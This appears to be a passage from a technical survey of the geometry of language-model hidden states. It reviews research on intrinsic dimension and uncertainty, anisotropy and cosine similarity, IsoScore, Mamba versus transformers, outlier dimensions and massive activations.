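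The second step is the weakest because a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation. The third requires text of a kind the model predicts well. When a model is confidently wrong, its entropy is low but its surprisal is high. If this explanation is right, the dimension should follow the entropy, and so reflect how unsure the model is rather than how wrong it is.

To show why dimension and entropy should rise together, Viswanathan and colleagues work through a toy case. Suppose a model only ever considers D tokens, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The expected entropy is then

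1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D ≈ ln D − 0.42.

This comes to 1.93 for 10 tokens, 2.60 for 20 and 3.28 for 40. Each doubling of D adds about 0.7, so the entropy grows with the logarithm of D. (Strictly, D probabilities that sum to 1 have only D − 1 dimensions, but the difference hardly matters when D is large.)

In the toy case, the dimension is the number of candidate tokens by construction. A real model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a 10-dimensional cloud could lie almost anywhere in the space of possible predictions, including where one token has nearly all the probability or where thousands of tokens share it. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold for other shapes and that it lacks a general proof.

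### Counterexamples and the inner layers

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) shows with three counterexamples that no such proof can exist without further assumptions. The simplest is to multiply every hidden state by the same number. All distances change by the same factor, so the ratios between them, and therefore the dimension, stay the same, but the entropy changes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 0.04.

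Another counterexample reverses the sign of every hidden state. This leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged, but with a suitable unembedding matrix the predictions go from almost evenly spread to almost certain. The last counterexample relies on entropy changing smoothly from point to point. A thin tube around a curve has three dimensions and the curve has one, yet their average entropies are nearly equal, so the average can't depend on dimension alone.

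These arguments rule out a law linking intrinsic dimension to entropy, but not a correlation between them. Training may arrange hidden states so that the two rise together, and Pedashenko and colleagues accept that correlations can arise this way. The scaling example also matters little in practice, because most current models rescale the final hidden state to a standard size just before the unembedding.

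The inner layers are a bigger problem for the explanation. Surprisal depends on the last layer's output, yet it already correlates with dimension in the early layers. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute this to a correlation above 0.6 between the dimension of the inner layers and that of the last layer. That isn't enough on its own, because if the last layer were the only connection and its dimension correlated with surprisal at 0.6, an inner layer whose dimension correlated with the last layer's at 0.6 would have a correlation of about 0.36 with surprisal.

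They also examined the inner layers using the tuned lens, which trains a small linear map for each layer to turn its hidden states into a provisional next-token prediction, and measured the entropy of those predictions. In several sizes of GPT-2, the correlation between dimension and provisional entropy was above 0.5 from the early layers onwards, and in Pythia from the middle layers. In Llama and OPT, there was no positive correlation until the late layers. Around layer 20 of Llama, the correlation was about −0.5, so texts with higher dimension there tended to have less uncertain provisional predictions.

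Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain the negative correlation. It may come from the lens, which only approximates what a layer "predicts". But if a larger dimension led to higher entropy through the softmax function, we would expect the same sign at layer 20 as at layer 32. So the three-step explanation is plausible for the last layer, but the correlation in the earlier layers needs another one.

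### Why shuffling gives opposite results

If intrinsic dimension reflects uncertainty, shuffling a text should raise it, because shuffled text is harder to predict. Shuffling does raise the dimension of prompt-level clouds. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled texts in blocks and measured the damage with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences two texts share. BLEU was 0.86 with blocks of 16 tokens, 0.42 with blocks of four, and 0.03 with single tokens.

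A milder experiment, which replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in Wikipedia passages with random ones and kept the rest in place, gave a similar result. The average dimension was clearly higher with only 10% of the words replaced, so the effect doesn't require scrambling the whole passage. The dimension stopped rising at around 40 to 60% replacement. The experiment doesn't separate uncertainty from meaning, though, because random words make a passage both less predictable and less coherent.

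Shuffling raises the dimension of single prompts but lowers the dimension of dataset-level clouds. Viswanathan and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for this discrepancy. In the main text, they argue that points with related meanings have a lower dimension. Shuffling a coherent text weakens the relation between its tokens, so its dimension rises. By the same rule, shuffling should also raise the dimension of a dataset-level cloud, because the last tokens of scrambled texts have even less in common than those of ordinary texts. In the appendix, they argue the opposite, that scrambled texts have a lower dimension because they share less meaning. There they explain the single-prompt result by the correlation between dimension and surprisal, but this can't explain the dataset-level result, because surprisal rises in both experiments.

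The simpler explanation, which avoids this conflict, is that scrambled texts have fewer ways to differ from one another, while the tokens within each text become less alike. The texts differ in fewer ways because a model can extract little from a scrambled text beyond which words occurred and which came last. Lee and colleagues' results on artificial sentences support this part of the explanation, since they found a higher dimension when more of the words could vary independently.

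Within an ordinary text, topic and style add little variation because they hardly change from one token to the next, and set phrases and recurring names bring many tokens close together. After shuffling, each token follows an unrelated one, and the information attention brings in varies more from token to token. This half of the explanation is less certain, because the two experiments also differed in how much text came before each token: up to 1,023 tokens for single prompts and 19 for the dataset-level clouds. Measuring the last tokens of many shuffled texts of 1,024 tokens would show whether the kind of cloud or the amount of context reverses the effect.

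The uncertainty view can't be a general account of intrinsic dimension, because shuffling raises surprisal in both clouds but raises the dimension in only one. Correlations across whole datasets are inconsistent too. For OPT, Viswanathan and colleagues quote correlations from earlier work by Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni of 0.51 using the expected simplex skewness (ESS) estimator and 0.13 using TwoNN. The TwoNN correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

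### Whether the correlation survives at a fixed length

Pedashenko and colleagues dispute the correlation even for single prompts. They report that dimension and entropy are essentially uncorrelated after controlling for text length. They kept 172,750 texts of at least 150 tokens from a collection made for detecting AI-written text, which contains news, essays, reviews, scientific abstracts and forum posts by people and language models. They measured the last layer of three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words.

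They mainly used an estimator called persistent homology dimension. One version connects all the points with the shortest possible network of lines and measures how the network's total length grows as points are added. For n points in d dimensions, the length grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d), so quadrupling the number of points doubles the length in a plane and multiplies it by about 3.5 in ten dimensions. The estimate uses a wider range of distances than TwoNN does.

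Intrinsic dimension correlated significantly with cross-entropy loss, or surprisal, but dividing the loss by the number of tokens left only a weak correlation. The paper's claim relies on this division to control for length, and how to interpret the result depends on whether the loss was a total over the text or an average per token. If it was a total, dividing it gives the average surprisal, the same quantity that Viswanathan and colleagues used. The first correlation would then mostly reflect the larger totals of longer texts, and the second would be a real failure to replicate their result. If the loss was already an average per token, as is usual, dividing it again gives a number that largely reflects length, and we can conclude little from the weak correlation.

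Pedashenko and colleagues did not hold length fixed in either case. Their texts varied in length, and they did not adjust the dimension estimates to account for this. Viswanathan and colleagues held length fixed and still found a clear correlation, so differences in length cannot fully explain it, at least for long texts from the Pile. Pedashenko and colleagues may still be right about shorter prose.

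In a third study, *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) used shorter texts and a different kind of cloud, in which each point is the last-token hidden state of one text. They built the cloud from 15,000 reference excerpts from the Pile and placed 2,000 other excerpts in it. Each of the 2,000 got its own dimension estimate, based on its 1,000 nearest reference points.

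| Study | Texts | Tokens per text | What the estimate describes | Estimator | Link with average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | The Pile, all sources | Exactly 1,024 | All tokens of one text | GRIDE, k = 4 | Clearly positive |
| Pedashenko and colleagues | News, essays, reviews, abstracts, forums | 150 or more | All tokens of one text | Persistent homology | Weak |
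| Domenichelli and colleagues | Prose from the Pile | At most 100 | The surroundings of one text among many | ESS, k = 1,000 | Weak to moderate |

Domenichelli and colleagues used perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal, which ranks texts in the same order. In the middle layers, its rank correlation with dimension was 0.37 for Pythia, 0.49 for Qwen2.5 and 0.16 for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. So ordinary texts that are harder to predict tend to have a higher dimension, even in the kind of cloud where shuffling lowers it. The correlation was close to zero in the early layers and weaker in the late layers than in the middle ones. Under the softmax explanation, it should be strongest near the output.

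They conclude that surprisal and dimension overlap but are not equivalent. Part of their evidence comes from training a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to predict each text's dimension. With surprisal as its only input, it did no better than guessing the average, whereas 46 features of wording and grammar explained 44 to 55% of the variation in the middle layers. But if the rank correlation between surprisal and dimension is 0.49, even a simple fitted curve should explain about a quarter of the variation. A random forest that has one input and splits the data into groups as small as two texts mostly fits noise, so this test understates what surprisal can predict, although the 46 features would still predict dimension better.

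The table doesn't identify one difference that explains the disagreement. The estimator alone is unlikely to explain it, since Pedashenko and colleagues found that theirs had a correlation above 0.67 with three others, including TwoNN, on the same hidden states. Running both groups' methods on the same texts, cut to the same length, would be a straightforward way to find the cause.

### Repetition as a common cause

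Repetition could make surprisal and dimension correlate even if neither affects the other. A model easily predicts a phrase it has already seen in the same text, which lowers surprisal. The repeated tokens also have hidden states close to those of the first occurrence, which can lower the dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues found that dimension in Gemma rose with the variety of word pairs (correlation 0.45) and fell when neighbouring sentences shared more content words (−0.40).

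Pedashenko and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3-8B continue 1,000 prompts at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Raising the temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. The base version, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, tended to repeat itself at low temperatures, and one of its texts repeats the sentence "Do not use auguries" dozens of times. The intrinsic dimension of its texts was low at those temperatures and rose quickly until the temperature reached 0.8. The instruction-trained version didn't have this problem, but the dimension of its texts still rose almost linearly with temperature, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

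Pedashenko and colleagues also scrambled the inner letters of every word, using the same scrambled form each time a word occurred so that the pattern of repeated words stayed intact. The median dimension rose from 8.7 to 11.2 in Gemma and from 8.1 to 10.3 in Qwen. These increases are large, given that scientific papers average about 7.5 and fiction about 10.5. In RoBERTa, which doesn't predict the next token, the dimension stayed at 9.1. The results for Gemma and Qwen fit the uncertainty view better than they fit the paper's description of dimension as robust to changes that preserve repetition. However, misspelled words also break into more tokens, so the scrambled texts were probably longer as well as harder to predict.

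The difference between genres is harder to attribute to one view. Fiction, opinion and forum posts had a higher intrinsic dimension than scientific prose in all three models. Domenichelli and colleagues, using a different method, similarly found a higher dimension in excerpts with many pronouns, subjects and verbs than in those with many common nouns and long words. A story may have more plausible continuations than an abstract, but it also has more people and events to keep track of.

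### Twenty-eight models on multiple-choice questions

If dimension reflects uncertainty, it should fall as a model settles on an answer. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, looked for this in 28 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions about grammar, sentiment, news topics, cause and effect, and school and university subjects. The researchers measured the dimension of clouds of vectors from the last token of each prompt, where the model must give the letter of its answer. Once a model is sure, these vectors need to encode little more than which letter to choose.

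The dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. To see when the answer formed, Joshi and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each layer's hidden states and checked how often the resulting prediction was correct. On the school and university questions, the Llama models' accuracy always rose most steeply after the peak in dimension. This fits the idea that information is first gathered and then narrowed down. But the peak was clear only in the MLP output, and the dimension of the hidden states themselves changed more gradually. In Pythia models doing arithmetic, accuracy started to rise just after the dimension reached a low point, so the order of events isn't the same for every task. Joshi and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

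Putting worked examples in the prompt lowered the intrinsic dimension of the last layer's MLP output. With up to 50 arithmetic examples, accuracy generally rose as the dimension fell. This was clearest in the larger Pythia models, though the 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception. This is what we would expect if dimension reflects uncertainty, since examples show the model what kind of answer to give.

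Comparisons between models support this view less. Llama models with a lower final-layer dimension tended to be more accurate on all nine sets of questions, but the rank correlation ranged from −0.14 to −0.94, and with only six models, only the −0.94 is statistically significant. When Joshi and colleagues included every model that did better than guessing, the ordinary correlation was still strongly negative for sentiment (−0.66 and −0.81) and for one of the two sets on cause and effect (−0.75), but it was between −0.09 and 0.25 for school and university subjects. They call final-layer dimension a very weak proxy for how well a model performs.

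Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of certainty, because a model can be sure and wrong. Comparing whole models can't show whether geometry differs between one model's correct and incorrect answers. Still, the individual results show that the final-layer dimension reveals little by itself. On COPA's two-option questions about cause and effect, the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B was right 85% of the time and the smallest GPT-2 was right 49% of the time, yet both had a final-layer dimension of 15.4.

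## Anisotropy and why unrelated texts look alike

Adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the distances between them unchanged, so their intrinsic dimension stays the same. The angles between them can change completely, because cosine similarity depends on where the hidden states lie relative to the origin. Anisotropy therefore needs its own explanation. It matters in practice because people often use cosine similarity to judge whether two texts have similar meanings, and in some models even unrelated sentences have a cosine similarity of almost 1.

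### How anisotropy came to look like a defect

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, studied language models with weight tying, which use one matrix as both the lookup table for tokens and the unembedding matrix. After training, most of the token vectors lay in a narrow cone. Gao and colleagues regarded this as a defect, because vectors that all point the same way are less able to express differences between words. They added a training penalty for high cosine similarity and reported better results in language modeling and translation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, later proved that token vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions despite this penalty.

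Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found the same pattern in the hidden states of GPT-2, BERT (a model that fills in missing words) and ELMo (an older recurrent model without attention layers). In GPT-2, the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose to almost 1 at layer 12. The only layer without anisotropy in any of the models was ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters and ignores context. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent in adding context to word vectors, or at least a by-product of it.

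Because of this finding, researchers should compare a cosine with the average for random pairs of words. If the same word in two sentences has a cosine of 0.95, but random pairs average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than a typical random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average for random pairs before interpreting any similarity.

### Token frequency and the optimizer

One explanation for the cone starts from the fact that most tokens are rare. If a model with hidden state h gives token i the probability pᵢ, the gradient of the surprisal with respect to that token's vector in the unembedding matrix is

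(pᵢ − yᵢ) h,

where yᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Each training step moves the correct token's vector towards h and every other vector away from it. A rare token is hardly ever correct, so its vector moves away from almost every hidden state, and the vectors of other rare tokens move the same way.

This doesn't shift the average token vector under plain gradient descent. The probabilities and the yᵢ each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary and the movements cancel. But most language models train with Adam, which divides each movement by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, called the second moment. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies these second moments as the root cause of anisotropy in token vectors. On average they are proportional to a token's frequency, so a token that is 100 times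 rarer moves 10 times as far for the same gradient. The movements no longer cancel, and the whole set of vectors drifts. The proposed fix, Coupled Adam, uses the vocabulary's average second moment for every token, which makes the movements cancel again.

Frequency and the optimizer are thus parts of a single explanation, which is convincing for token vectors. It explains less about hidden states. These depend on the weights of every layer, and in Kulkarni and colleagues' models their geometry hardly correlated with that of the unembedding matrix.

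### Attention and syntax

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found anisotropy where token frequency shouldn't directly cause it, both in language models with other training objectives and in transformers trained on data other than text. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), also examined untrained transformer layers and linked anisotropy to sharp attention, in which a token takes nearly all its information from one other token. Sharp attention requires one attention score to be far above the rest, and they hypothesize that hidden states become anisotropic as the model learns to produce such scores. They acknowledge that the untrained layers can't show whether this happens during training. Attention also can't be the only cause of anisotropy, because ELMo's upper layers are anisotropic and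 don't use attention.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of anisotropy in the structure of language and the way training amplifies it. They argue that syntax favours arranging word vectors along a few nearly flat directions. Suppose the vectors near a word's usual position form a slightly curved sheet. At distance t from that position, the sheet departs from its tangent plane by only about t², or about 0.01 when t = 0.1. Weight updates along the curved directions are smaller in the same proportion, so training strengthens the flat directions faster.

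The effect should be strongest for frequent words if their vectors stay closest to their usual positions. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less during training (correlation about −0.5), but in two EuroBERT models the correlations were weak (−0.2 and 0.1).

Bernas and colleagues then identified the directions in which the hidden states of ten models varied most early in training. Weight gradients along these directions often had at least ten times the energy (squared size) of gradients along other directions, though the gap narrowed later. This is weaker support than it looks, because a weight gradient is the product of a layer's input and an error signal. Directions in which the input varies more therefore tend to have larger gradients, whatever caused the variation. The test also didn't vary syntax. Training models on text with the same word frequencies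 but scrambled word order would be a more direct check.

### A few coordinates can dominate the cosine

All these explanations treat anisotropy as a property of the whole cloud, but a single coordinate can produce it. Suppose the hidden states of two unrelated tokens each consist of 768 random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each vector has a squared length of about 768, the products of matching entries mostly cancel, and the cosine is typically within 0.04 of zero. Now replace one entry with 50 in both vectors. It adds 2,500 to the dot product and to each squared length, so the cosine becomes about

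2,500 / (2,500 + 767) ≈ 0.765.

The tokens are no more alike in the other 767 coordinates than before. Real similarity also becomes harder to detect. If the cosine over those 767 coordinates alone were 0.3, the overall cosine would rise only from 0.765 to 0.84.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that older language models come close to this example. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They then removed the three largest contributors and checked how well the remaining coordinates predicted the original cosines.

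| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Variation in cosine explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 15% |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.13 | 3% | 99% |

The last two columns describe different problems. A coordinate that is 50 for every token raises all cosines but hardly changes the ranking of pairs by similarity, while a coordinate that varies between tokens changes the ranking too. In the example above, two unrelated tokens with values of 50 and 5 in that coordinate have a cosine of 0.16, compared with 0.765 if both values are 50. In the transformers in the table, most of the variation in cosine came from a few such coordinates, even though removing them barely changed the predictions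 of GPT-2 and XLNet.

### Centring and standardizing

Centring subtracts the average hidden state, which removes a constant offset. Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate can dominate because of its scale.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections against human ratings of how similar or related the words were in 4,577 pairs. Standardizing worked best and improved the match in nearly every layer of all four transformers; the exceptions were the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied too much. Removing the top seven principal components failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector helped everywhere, though often less than standardizing.

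After correction, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. Earlier studies that used raw cosines had concluded that late layers lose information about word meaning. At least for these models, that apparent loss was largely an artefact of a few coordinates.

Standardizing uses means and standard deviations from a reference sample, so the corrected cosine between two texts depends on which other texts are in that sample. It also treats each coordinate separately, so it can leave a dominant direction in place if that direction is spread across many coordinates.

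### IsoScore

The average cosine combines two properties: how far the cloud lies from the origin and how unevenly it spreads around its own centre. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, reserve the word "isotropic" for an even spread, meaning equal variance in every direction. Their score centres the data, finds the variances λ₁ to λₙ along the principal directions, and measures how far these are from being equal. The published formula has several steps but simplifies to

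k = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1).

Here k is another soft count of directions. It equals n when all the variances are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. Applying both measures to variants of the 768-dimensional example shows how they can disagree:

| One coordinate of the cloud | Average cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Varies like all the others | 0 | 1 |
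| Is 50 for every token | 0.765 | almost 1 |
| Varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 50 | 0 | 0.001 |

The average cosine suggests strong anisotropy in the second cloud and none in the third, but IsoScore suggests the opposite. Centring a cloud brings its average cosine close to 0 whatever its shape, so a low average after centring doesn't show that the hidden states use all directions evenly.

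Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 in GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, and the scores did not decrease significantly with depth. Ethayarajh's finding that deeper layers are generally more anisotropic therefore depends on the measure. Rudman and colleagues also found lower average cosines than earlier studies did. They suspect sampling noise, because some of those studies used as few as 1,000 pairs. But an average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so sampling noise can't explain a large difference.

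*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) showed that IsoScore comes out too low unless there are many more points than dimensions. After centring, the hidden states of a 50-token text can vary in at most 49 directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions their IsoScore can't exceed 0.012.

### Transformers and state space models

If attention causes anisotropy, models without attention should have less of it. State space models such as Mamba offer a test. Instead of attending to earlier tokens, each layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, the recurrent state h, and updates it with every token:

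hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ.

Here uₜ is the input for token t, yₜ is the output, and the matrices A, B and C depend on the input. The layer adds its result to a residual stream, so these models also have hidden states in the sense used for transformers.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared about 500,000 hidden states per layer from two transformers (Pythia and Falcon) and two state space models of matching size (Mamba and FalconMamba). The state space models had much higher IsoScores, while a single direction dominated the transformers' variance. Jamba2, which mixes both kinds of layer, allowed a comparison within one model. The largest direction's share of the variance jumped after each attention layer and fell steadily over the Mamba layers that followed. (The paper's text also has IsoScore rising at the attention layers, which would mean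 more isotropy and is probably a slip.)

This is the best evidence that attention produces a dominant direction, because the layers belong to the same network and process the same text. The degree of anisotropy still varies between transformers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite work by Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer that found Pythia models less anisotropic than other transformers.

The difference in shape had little effect on what the hidden states contained. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes to read facts such as a person's occupation from them, and limited how many dimensions the probes could use. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of model at each limit, and fell by similar amounts when they removed the directions with the most variance. The ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens also overlapped strongly between Pythia and Mamba at similar depths.

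In *Lost in State Space*, by contrast, Wagh and Singh (2026) seem to find extreme anisotropy in a small, 130-million-parameter Mamba model. They took ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets, and compared the model's recurrent states after the last token. The average cosine was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. When they instead averaged the model's outputs over all the tokens in each sentence, the average cosine was 0.453, with a standard deviation of 0.328.

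The two studies measured different vectors and used different measures. A recurrent state is a layer's internal memory, and Wagh and Singh suggest that the layer's weights push it in much the same direction for every input. The hidden states in the residual stream are separate vectors. IsoScore ignores a common offset that can bring the average cosine close to 1. The low value for averaged outputs also isn't stable. The same method gave an average cosine of 0.9966 across 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B, a standard test of sentence similarity.

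Wagh and Singh describe the final recurrent states as collapsed. A classifier trained on them to recognize grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. But a classifier trained on the same kind of state judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The very small differences between the states therefore still contained usable information.

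### Whether anisotropy helps or harms

*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes degenerate output, such as repetitive text, to anisotropic token representations. It introduces a training method that spreads the representations out and a new decoding method (a way of choosing tokens) to use with it. Together they improved the text in automatic and human evaluations. This combined result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from lower anisotropy, because the decoding method could also reduce repetition.

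Rudman and Eickhoff argue that anisotropy helps performance. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks with a penalty that could raise or lower a version of IsoScore adapted to small samples. Performance tended to fall when they made the hidden states more isotropic, while reducing isotropy gave a higher average score than using no penalty in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task. Most gains were under one point, and none exceeded 1.3. The researchers also tuned the penalty's settings for each task, an extra search that the unpenalized models didn't have. All three models are small and from 2020 or earlier, and fine-tuning may not show what would happen if the penalty applied throughout training.

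One proposed reason anisotropy could help is that classification works best when hidden states form separate clusters, which is incompatible with an even spread. Bernas and colleagues suggest that anisotropy may act as a natural regularizer by restricting the model to fewer directions, which helps it generalize. Their experiments measured gradients and did not test generalization.

The two sides are partly discussing different properties. Rudman and Eickhoff also tried a version of Gao and colleagues' cosine penalty and found that it mainly shifted the average hidden state towards zero, while the adapted IsoScore stayed between 0.004 and 0.007. A large common offset can therefore harm cosine comparisons while uneven variance helps a classifier. Neither property appears essential to language modeling, since Mamba's hidden states are much more isotropic than those of transformers and it performs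 comparably. Researchers have mostly used effective rank to study the separate question of whether isotropy predicts performance across models.

### What a raw cosine can show

A raw cosine is almost useless as a measure of similarity in meaning without a baseline for random pairs. A cosine of 0.9 is high in Word2Vec, where random words average 0.13, but below the average for random words in layer 11 of XLNet. A similarity threshold chosen for one model or layer is therefore not reliable in another.

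Within one model and layer, ranking text pairs by cosine can still be informative. In Wagh and Singh's comparison on STS-B, RoBERTa's averaged hidden states had a mean cosine of 0.984, yet the ranking of sentence pairs by cosine correlated at 0.65 with human ratings. The mean cosine is also a poor predictor of how well the ranking matches those ratings. Reading Mamba's output at the end of each 32-token block gave a higher mean cosine than averaging over all tokens (0.9999 against 0.9966) but also a better correlation with the ratings (0.32 against 0.24).

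Centring or standardizing vectors makes their cosines easier to compare, but a high corrected cosine still doesn't have to reflect shared meaning. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared centred vectors from the lookup tables of six recent models. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, the five nearest neighbours of "run" were all the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, not "running", "runner" or "ran". These vectors come before any processing of context, so hidden states may behave differently. Anisotropy also varied widely among the tables, and GPT-OSS-120B's was about 60 times the next highest. Checking whether a cosine reflects meaning in a given model requires comparing it with human ratings or another outside standard, as Timkey and van Schijndel did.

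## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Extreme values in a few coordinates can dominate the cosine between two hidden states, and they distort some other measures even more. There are two kinds, which need different explanations and corrections. An outlier dimension is a coordinate with extreme values for most inputs, and these are most common in the last layer. A massive activation is a huge value at just a few tokens, usually including the first, and it occurs mainly in the middle layers. The two can occur in entirely different coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports ten coordinates in Llama 2 7B with large values across many tokens, none of which held a massive activation.

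### A default towards frequent words

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each: Pythia, Mistral, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, OPT, Gemma 2 and Stable LM 2. They recorded the last-layer hidden state from which each model predicted the next token, ranked the absolute values of all coordinates across all passages, and treated the top 1% as extreme. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median value was in that 1%, which means it was extreme for at least about half the passages. Each model had between 4 and 38 such coordinates out of several thousand.

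Setting the outlier dimensions to zero reduced Pythia's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, and Qwen2.5's from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only its 36 outlier dimensions kept, it predicted just 195 different tokens, and about 30% of its predictions were "the". It was right 4.7% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% when only 36 random dimensions were kept.

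A token's logit is a sum with one term per coordinate, so Macocco and colleagues could calculate how much the outlier dimensions contributed to each prediction. When Pythia predicted a token that its 36 outlier dimensions boost, those dimensions added about as much to the token's logit as the other 5,084 coordinates combined.

Pythia's outlier dimensions raise the logit of "the" by a nearly constant amount, even when another word fits better. Pythia can still predict the other word because the remaining coordinates raise that word's logit by more. Macocco and colleagues showed this with tokens such as "States", which Pythia predicted equally often with and without its outlier dimensions. When Pythia predicted "States", the outlier dimensions still added about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as when it predicted "the". An increase of 5 multiplies a token's odds by about 150, but the other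 coordinates increased the logit of "States" even more.

Only five of the eight models fit this account. OPT and Gemma lost almost no accuracy without their outlier dimensions, while Stable LM lost a lot but showed no clear preference for frequent words. Early in training, the default of predicting frequent words doesn't depend on outlier dimensions. After 500 training steps, Pythia already predicted frequent words too often, although it had only one outlier dimension. Removing the outlier dimensions began to matter around step 4,000.

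A constant default affects geometric measures because it gives every hidden state a shared component. If 36 coordinates were ten times as large as the other 5,084, they would hold 41% of each vector's squared length. Strong anisotropy in the last layer can therefore reflect how often words occur in the language and depend little on the text. Centring the hidden states removes the shared component.

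### Where massive activations occur

Sun, Chen and colleagues define a massive activation as a value larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size of the values in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. Its massive activations occurred in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Llama 2 13B had them only at the first token, whereas Mixtral also had them at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

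The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Setting the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero ruined its predictions and reduced its average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values had no measurable effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations work like a bias, a constant the model adds regardless of the input.

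*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test on more models and found that many don't need these values. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
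| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

They found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations. The last column shows that replacing the values with their averages did no harm in any of these models, which supports the idea that the values act as constants.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the first token's massive activations to the fact that it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, which moves its hidden state towards a particular direction. One or two early MLP steps then produce an output that grows with the square of the hidden state's component along that direction, creating huge values in a few fixed coordinates. Later layers add only small amounts to those coordinates,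 so the values persist until a layer near the end adds similar values with the opposite sign. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can produce them elsewhere because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, much as a first token does.

Architecture affects where massive activations appear. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that they spike just before the ordinary attention layers in models where only some layers use ordinary attention.

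### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention even though its meaning has little to do with the text being processed. It is usually the first token. Each layer has several attention heads, which separately gather information from earlier tokens. The softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

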